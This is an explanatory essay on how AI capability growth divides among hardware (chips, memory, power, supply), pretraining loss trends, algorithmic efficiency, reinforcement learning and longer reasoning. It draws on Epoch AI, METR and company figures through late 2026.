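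The pattern of the links matters as well as their speed. Google connects its training chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap round. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the most distant chips are half a ring apart in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This distance does little to slow dense training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, any token may be routed to an expert on any chip, so Google uses a different layout for serving, with at most seven hops between chips.

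A faster chip thus improves AI performance less than its arithmetic speed would suggest if its memory and links have not kept up, and more if they have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's findings, gives an example of the second case. In a year, the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and links, grew 4.6-fold.

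### The chips of late 2026

Google now makes two TPUs, the 8t for pretraining and the 8i for reasoning and serving. The table compares them with Rubin, using figures from NVIDIA and from Gupta and Mugazambi. The fifth row repeats the calculation above for 4-bit numbers.

| | Rubin GPU | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
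| Memory | 288 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Chips in one rack or pod | 72 | 9,600 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per parameter read, at full speed | 456 | 483 | 294 |
| Memory of the rack or pod | 20.7 TB | 2,074 TB | 295 TB |

One Rubin GPU can do nearly three times as much arithmetic per second as one TPU 8t, but a pod of 8t chips can do as much as 48 racks of Rubins. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* makes the same comparison and notes that training takes thousands of chips anyway. Rubin and the 8t have almost the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, while the TPU 8i has a much lower ratio, which suits it to serving trained models.

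### Are GPUs and TPUs interchangeable?

GPUs and TPUs are mostly interchangeable for training leading AI models. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, while OpenAI and xAI have trained theirs mainly on Nvidia GPUs, and all three companies have had models at or near the frontier. Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google Cloud offers Nvidia's Rubin systems as well as its own TPUs. Switching between the two takes engineering time because the fastest routines are specific to a chip, but nobody has shown that either kind gives a model an ability the other can't.

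GPUs and TPUs compete for the same parts, which matters for a forecast that lists them as separate sources of computing power. Epoch AI found that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. When those parts are scarce, producing more TPUs can reduce the number of GPUs that can be made.

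Even so, TPU output is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s (2022 Nvidia GPUs, the usual unit of comparison), and twice as much as those shipped in the previous quarter.

GPUs and TPUs are less interchangeable for serving very large models. All the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model must stay in memory, preferably on chips connected by fast links. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, too little for Kimi K3, which takes up 1.4 terabytes. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for about 20 trillion parameters at 8 bits each with no room for users' KV caches, or about 10 trillion if the caches take half the space. A pod of TPU 8i chips has 14 times as much memory as a Rubin rack.

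Models can exceed this limit. DeepSeek, for example, described serving its V3 model from units of 320 GPUs in 40 servers. But traffic between racks is slower, so a model much larger than its rack is expensive to run. Reinforcement learning also becomes expensive, because the model has to produce many answers during training. To address this, Nvidia plans a larger rack for its Rubin Ultra chip, which Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Superchip for late 2026* lists for the second half of 2027. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) mentions rumours that the rack will be delayed to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rumour directly.

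### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Training compute is a product of four things:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × training time.

Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 GPUs for 72 days. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 72 days is 6.2 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would have performed about 10²⁶ operations. The run took about 4 × 10²⁵, or 40% of the maximum. The rest of the capacity is lost when chips wait for data or for each other, or when one fails. According to ServeTheHome, Google's pods use optical switches to disconnect a failed chip and connect a spare before training resumes from a saved copy.

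Epoch AI measured how fast each factor has grown in large training runs. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and speed per chip by 1.41. The share of peak speed that chips achieved grew by a factor of only about 1.1, an estimate based on 22 models. Without that last factor, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth in computing power on a logarithmic scale, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter.

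Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for long. Chips and training methods improve during a run, so beyond a certain length, a developer would end up with a stronger model by starting later. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Since training time has recently grown by 1.4 times a year, reaching the limit would cut growth in compute from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers add chips faster. They can do this by combining sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

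Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports in its November 2026 figures that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. At those rates, spending has to grow about 3.4 times a year (5 / 1.49) to make up the difference, which is close to Epoch's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing therefore provides about a quarter of the growth in compute, and higher spending provides the rest.

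The two trends cover different years, and performance per dollar improves in jumps. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google advertises up to 2.7 times more training per dollar for the TPU 8t than for its predecessor, so another jump may be under way. Even if performance per dollar doubled every year, spending would still have to grow 2.5-fold each year to sustain the trend.

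A year of this growth multiplies compute by five. By the corrected three-term law, five times Chinchilla's compute, well divided between parameters and text, lowers the loss by about 0.039. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 850 times Chinchilla's compute. For a pretraining run of that size, five times the compute would lower the loss by only 0.012, and a year's improvement in chips alone would lower it by 0.003. These estimates assume the methods of 2022 and extrapolate the law far beyond the runs it was fitted to, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even so, hardware growth at the usual pace seems unable to explain the recent fall of 0.156 a year in OpenAI's loss on its own code.

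### How long can the largest runs outgrow the supply of chips?

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. The computing used in the largest training runs is growing by a factor of 5 a year. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing will double each year.

A single training run still uses a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, a run half a year later would take about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, or roughly 0.55% of that annual total. If this share doubled every year, it would reach 100%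 in the middle of 2033.

The trend would have to break well before that, because no developer has all the chips. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It used about half of its computing that year to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and developers generally use more of their research computing for experiments than for final training runs. If a developer had an eighth of the world's chips and used a quarter of their yearly output on one training run, that run would take 3% of the world total, a share the trend passes in mid-2028. If it had a quarter of the chips and used 60% of their output on one run, it could keep up with the trend until autumn 2030. Training with 8-bit numbers would double what the same chips can do and add a year to either date.

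Developers are taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing is now quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In a simple hypothetical case from Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, the two companies' combined share of the world's computing power starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

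After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply. For the supply to quadruple each year while chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, the world would have to multiply its spending on AI chips and data centres by 2.7 each year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $7 trillion in 2029, around 6% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this growth would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop if compute growth slows, because even flat spending would keep adding chips.

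### Electricity, parts and money

New electricity supply takes years to arrange. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the capacity of American data centres at about 40 gigawatts and projected up to 90 by 2030, with about 30 of that for AI. The most recent American power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. Drawing on an existing plant can lead to disputes. When Amazon wanted 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the company would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

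This projection is hard to reconcile with the growth in chip sales. In a later set of projections, Epoch AI assumes that the United States will keep half of the world's AI capacity, so 30 gigawatts there would mean about 60 worldwide. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At that rate, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents needed about 17 gigawatts, so reaching 60 by the end of 2030 would multiply the power supply by about three and a half. Computing power per watt in leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If that continues, the world's AI computing power could grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, well below 2.5. The calculation is rough, since the American projection is two years old and Epoch itself called it arguably conservative. But unless power supply or efficiency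 grows much faster than this, there won't be enough power to run many of the chips that current trends imply.

Construction is another, milder constraint. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The computing power of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Epoch AI put it at 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

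The scarcest part has changed over time. The first bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, was packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that leading AI chips sit beside their HBM on a thin layer of silicon whose wiring is too dense for ordinary packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does nearly all of this specialized packaging. TSMC expanded, and the shortage eased during 2025.

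Memory has since become the larger problem. By Epoch AI's estimate, its share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between 2024 and 2025, while total spending on components rose from about $22 billion to $52 billion. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month. At eight stacks of HBM per Rubin GPU, that requires at least 576,000 stacks a month. Processors are less of a concern, since the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. The boards that hold the finished packages are also in demand, and NVIDIA (2026) has made agreements with two suppliers to expand their production.

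So far, companies have kept spending on AI chips. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in a single quarter, $20 billion of it from Rubin systems, and its commitments to suppliers and customers rose to $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise capital or use up savings to build faster.

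### A 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI made the 30-gigawatt estimate in August 2024 as part of a larger effort to work out how large a training run could be by 2030. Its central estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch considered four limits separately.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
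| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit is that training proceeds in steps, and each step must wait for the one before. Adding chips lets a developer process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount, the extra text barely improves the correction each step makes to the model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips starts to reduce efficiency well before training reaches this limit, at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, though processing more text per step might raise that threshold.

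Epoch based its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1, whose training chips needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times more efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long, so the power needed would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. Electricity looked like the first limit that training would reach, followed by the supply of chips.

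Compute has since grown 5 times a year, a little faster than the 4 times the forecast assumed. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would need 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶. A developer would reach that size in early 2029 if compute keeps growing 5 times a year, and by the end of 2030 if growth slows to 3 times. Chip production also looks better than expected. Epoch had guessed that developers could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to one run by 2030. The industry had sold the equivalent of 20 million by the end of 2025, and if that total grows 2.5 times a year, it would approach 800 million by the end of 2029.

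Estimates of electricity use have risen. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later concluded that the largest training runs of 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The upper figure is more than half of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch projected in 2024 for all AI in the United States.

The 2024 study described what was technically feasible for a developer willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it mostly left aside whether anyone would. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expected the trends to continue, but it listed investors changing their minds and tight regulation among the most likely reasons they might not. Epoch's May 2026 warning about spending takes the concern about investment further.

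The central forecast still holds even if an electricity shortage slows the growth in supply. If the world's AI computing grows only 1.7 times a year, it will perform about 2 × 10³⁰ operations a year by mid-2030, assuming the same 16-bit speed and 40% efficiency as before. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use roughly 9% of that, compared with about half a percent for the largest run at the end of 2025. One developer could complete it in a little over four months with a quarter of the world's AI chips.

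## How much progress comes from better training methods and longer reasoning

The best direct evidence of how fast pretraining is improving comes from OpenAI, which recorded the loss of its base models (models that have only been pretrained) on internal code it had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

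Most of that improvement is recent. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started to fall with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did over a year later.

GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%. Going from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the 2026 pace, or about three years at the earlier pace.

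### Why the loss should have slowed down

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold speed-up, to 0.156 a year from February 2026, without counting OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and METR now gives a range of four to ten times, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In the three-term law, only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink. With the corrected constants and a good split between parameters and text, that part is proportional to C^−0.178, where C is training compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and 5^−0.178 is 0.75, so the part above the floor should shrink by about a quarter each year. A fall of 0.040 in one year would be followed by falls of 0.030 and 0.0225 in the next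 two.

Hardware could still explain the 2026 fall if the floor for OpenAI's code is low enough, but nobody knows where the floor is. A single year of fivefold growth in compute would lower the loss from 0.9 by 0.156 only if the loss started about 0.62 above the floor, which puts the floor below 0.3. An ideal predictor would then typically give the correct token a probability of about 75%. This is possible because code is repetitive, but then the growth in compute before 2026 should also have lowered the loss a lot, if OpenAI had spent it on pretraining.

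The total fall in loss since GPT-4 is easier to explain. Compute growing fivefold a year increases about 280-fold over three and a half years. By the same law, that is enough to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 if the floor is below about 0.67. This calculation is crude because the exponent comes from web text and 2022 methods, but it suggests that growth in compute could explain the size of the fall, though its timing remains hard to explain.

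One explanation, from the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which was long enough for another very large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The similar scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 fit this explanation, since they mean that part of the 2026 fall was only a return to a level that a bigger model had already reached.

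Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, also fits. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before. A company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. But the two companies use different test texts, so their curves are not directly comparable. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again once it has used up the backlog.

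### How far the loss record can be trusted

OpenAI has not published the training compute of these models. Raschka would have liked to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would separate progress in methods from progress in hardware, because a fall in loss at constant compute would have to come from methods or data. The published plot has dates on the axis, so it combines the effects of methods, data and hardware.

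The small test sample is a lesser problem because all the models are tested on the same text. An unusually hard passage raises all their losses, so its effect partly cancels out in comparisons between them.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the comparison more. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the company may not have corrected for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 100 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, or 91 in total. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 95 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 91/95, or 0.96, per token. Without a correction, the change would hide real progress in 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

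Toby Ord suspects that the result is an artefact of the text chosen. Recent models are trained on a larger share of code, so their loss on code could fall without much improvement elsewhere. Ivanov tested something close to this on models with downloadable weights, correcting for their tokenizers. The models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection rose and fell together, and his results hardly depended on which text he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI may have changed its training mix more sharply than those models' developers did.

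The two main capability indices, Epoch AI's and METR's, show no bend in early 2026, which is another reason for caution. On 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how well they use a long output, and both skills raise a model's score on the indices. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's models have relied on the two skills in different proportions at different times. If they are right, OpenAI's progress came mostly from reasoning while the loss was flat and more from pretraining afterwards, with the total rising at a fairly steady rate.

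### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means needing less compute to reach a given result. If an old method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 5 × 10²³, the new method has a compute multiplier of 2. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10.

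Retraining old models with every new method would be very expensive, so researchers usually estimate the trend statistically. They collect the sizes, training data and losses of models from different years, and fit a scaling law with an extra term for the date. The date term shows how much less compute a later model needed for the same loss.

Three well-known estimates look similar. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Amodei guessed about 4 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year from the prices of open models, after removing the fall in hardware prices. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is a coincidence, because the figures describe different things.

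He thinks Epoch's estimate mostly reflects gains that depend on scale. Around 2018, researchers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model. Suppose it needs a tenth of the LSTM's compute at the scale of 2018 and a hundredth at the scale of 2025. A developer who adopted it in 2018 and then only bought chips would appear to have made another 10-fold gain from better algorithms, a factor of about 1.4 a year, without any new idea. Chinchilla's better split between parameters and text also helps more at larger scale.

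Byrnes estimates the remaining improvements to the core learning method at less than tenfold from 2018 to early 2026, or about 1.3 times a year. Mixture-of-experts designs account for a factor of two or three. Gundlach and colleagues examined five other well-known changes, which together added a factor of less than 1.5, and Byrnes allows another factor of two for tricks they left out.

He thinks Amodei's figure involves double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, but when it buys more chips, delays between them reduce this to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times faster, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same gain twice. Such gains are also limited, since no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

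The third estimate is of how much the cost of running a model has fallen. Byrnes attributes most of that fall to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and can then give answers that used to require a much bigger model. But somebody has to train the large model first, so this kind of efficiency depends on scale too.

Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat allows a rough check. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown.

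| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9 times a year. Excluding better text as well, it is 12.5-fold, or 1.4 times a year. Byrnes guessed the individual factors, choosing them so that they multiply to 600, and he says he has never trained a language model. The total is reliable, though, and is much less than the 16,000-fold saving that Amodei's rate would give over seven years.

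The share of progress attributed to better methods depends on which estimate is used. Compute grows fivefold a year, so if methods add a threefold yearly gain, effective compute grows 15-fold, and methods account for 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share falls to 29% if the gain is 1.9-fold and to about 14% if it is 1.3-fold. None of these estimates covers reinforcement learning or reasoning, which give a model new abilities and are hard to express as a reduction in pretraining compute.

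If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, then the method and the chips are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. A developer with few chips would get much less out of the same method.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help find better methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of how much they help. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. AP (2026) reported the finding as a doubling of the pace in about a year.

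Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a *Shortform* thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause for Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025, which is that the company may only have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up that year, and each company has had only one such speedup, of about the same size.

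Epoch AI's published scores partly support this. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, before the faster rise began, and scored 7.5 points higher than the company's best model from four months earlier. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic adopted reasoning early but scaled up the training for it much later. That is plausible, but the public scores cannot confirm it.

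Larger models may account for another part. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's data on Anthropic and finds that they fit a one-off jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

Anthropic provides more direct evidence of faster work, reporting that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in a piece listed in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. It makes sense that productivity rose less than code output, because the extra code is worth less than the code a programmer would have written first. Doubling individual productivity might not double the pace of research,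 because researchers also have to wait for chips to test new ideas.

AI assistance probably speeds up research at Anthropic, but a factor of two is better attributed to assistance, larger models and reinforcement learning together.

### How reinforcement learning improves a model

Reinforcement learning mostly uses tasks whose results a program can check. For a set of maths problems, it works roughly as follows:

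1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a score of 1 or 0.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average score from each score. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make every token in the solutions with positive scores more probable and every token in the others less probable.

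Over many problems, the model picks up habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working, without anyone having to write examples of them. But if all eight solutions are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally, and better pretraining widens the range of problems the model can learn from.

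Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how the gains grow with compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. In an invented example, a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a steepness of 1 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about three percentage points.

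Many details of the training method changed only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, while a few changed the ceiling. A larger base model also had a higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's ceiling with a fraction of the compute, so parameters and reinforcement learning complemented each other in these experiments. The team's largest run ended close to the performance extrapolated from the early part of its curve, but it took 100,000 GPU-hours, well under 1% of the compute of the largest runs at leading companies. The ceiling also applies to a fixed set of problems, and a developer can always add harder ones.

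Almost none of this improvement shows up in the loss. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the capabilities of Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss.

### How longer reasoning improves an answer

A model can also improve an answer by using more computation to produce it. The simplest way is to write a longer chain of reasoning before answering. Each new token can build on the ones before it, so the model can work step by step through a problem it could not have solved all at once. Another way is to make several attempts and choose one.

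If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 5%, this is 64% with 20 attempts and over 99% with 100. This only helps if something can pick out the right attempt. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do that, which is one reason progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming. For an essay or a business plan, the same model or another one has to judge the attempts.

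In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared giving a model more compute while it answers with using a bigger model. They gave a model school math competition problems and let it revise its answers or search among many partial solutions, with a second model scoring the steps. Matching the method to each problem's difficulty made the extra compute about four times as efficient as sampling many answers and keeping the best one.

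With the same total compute, a small model given extra reasoning outperformed a model about 14 times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved without it. On the hardest problems, extra reasoning helped very little, and using the compute for a larger model worked better. Inference compute can therefore substitute for parameters only on problems the model already has some chance of solving. The models in this study are old, and later reinforcement learning has made models much better at using long chains of reasoning, so the range of problems where this substitution works has certainly changed.

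### What the capability index shows

On Epoch AI's index, the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the line for the others, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace.

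If the old trend had continued, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. The difference of nearly 19 points is about half of the total rise since GPT-4, but reasoning does not account for all of it. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend includes everything else that improved after February 2025. Epoch also warned in April 2026 that its evidence of a speed-up comes mostly from programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

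The same index allows closer comparisons between versions of a model with the same or nearly the same pretraining but different reasoning training or different amounts of compute per answer.

| Less reasoning | More reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 |
| o3, 147.1 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 0.5 |
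| GPT-5, 150.0 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, 153.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, 156.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 3.0 |

Training a model to reason adds about six points, or about five months of progress at the current pace. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute per answer than the standard reasoning models, score up to three points higher. The gain from Pro seems to be growing, which would fit METR's idea that models are getting better at using long outputs, but the uncertainty in each score is about as large as the gains.

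Although GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had a similar pretraining loss, GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher, 14 months later. GPT-4.5 had scored 4 points lower than o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month before it. In early 2025, training a model to reason was clearly a better way to improve it than making it bigger.

Ivanov estimated this kind of progress in open models using a formula that predicts a model's index score from its loss and release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, of which he found 6.9 points, or 52% (with a range of 35% to 75%), at constant loss. The other 6.4 points a year accompanied lower loss. This 6.4-point rate is close to the pace of the whole frontier before reasoning models, though this may be a coincidence.

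The 52% covers everything that raises scores without lowering loss, including distillation from stronger models and training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. It also applies to a period when reinforcement learning was new and developers were quickly scaling it up.

### The hardware that better methods use

People who favour the hardware forecast can reasonably reply that reasoning and reinforcement learning run on the same chips as pretraining and need a great many of them.

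Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 40 times as many. A company that offers this much reasoning to all its users needs far more chips, or has to limit how much the model reasons.

Reinforcement learning takes even more computation. Suppose a model of this size makes 16 attempts at a problem, with 20,000 tokens each. Writing a token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes another 6N, so the 320,000 tokens require about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. With the same computation, the model could be pretrained on about 430,000 tokens of text and would learn something from each of them, whereas the attempts yield only 16 scores of right or wrong. Reinforcement learning is still worthwhile, but only because it trains the model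 on exactly what the developer wants it to do.

Research into new methods also uses hardware. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the better split between parameters and training text, and Byrnes suggests that the cost of such experiments is one reason the earlier mistake went uncorrected for two years. AI research assistants add to the demand for hardware because they run on chips and propose more experiments.

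But the reply does not support the forecast that more parameters and more chips will be enough. The chips of early 2025 could run both GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, and o3-mini scored higher, despite being smaller, because OpenAI had trained it differently. Better methods let a developer get more from the same chips, though the chips still limit how far the developer can take those methods.

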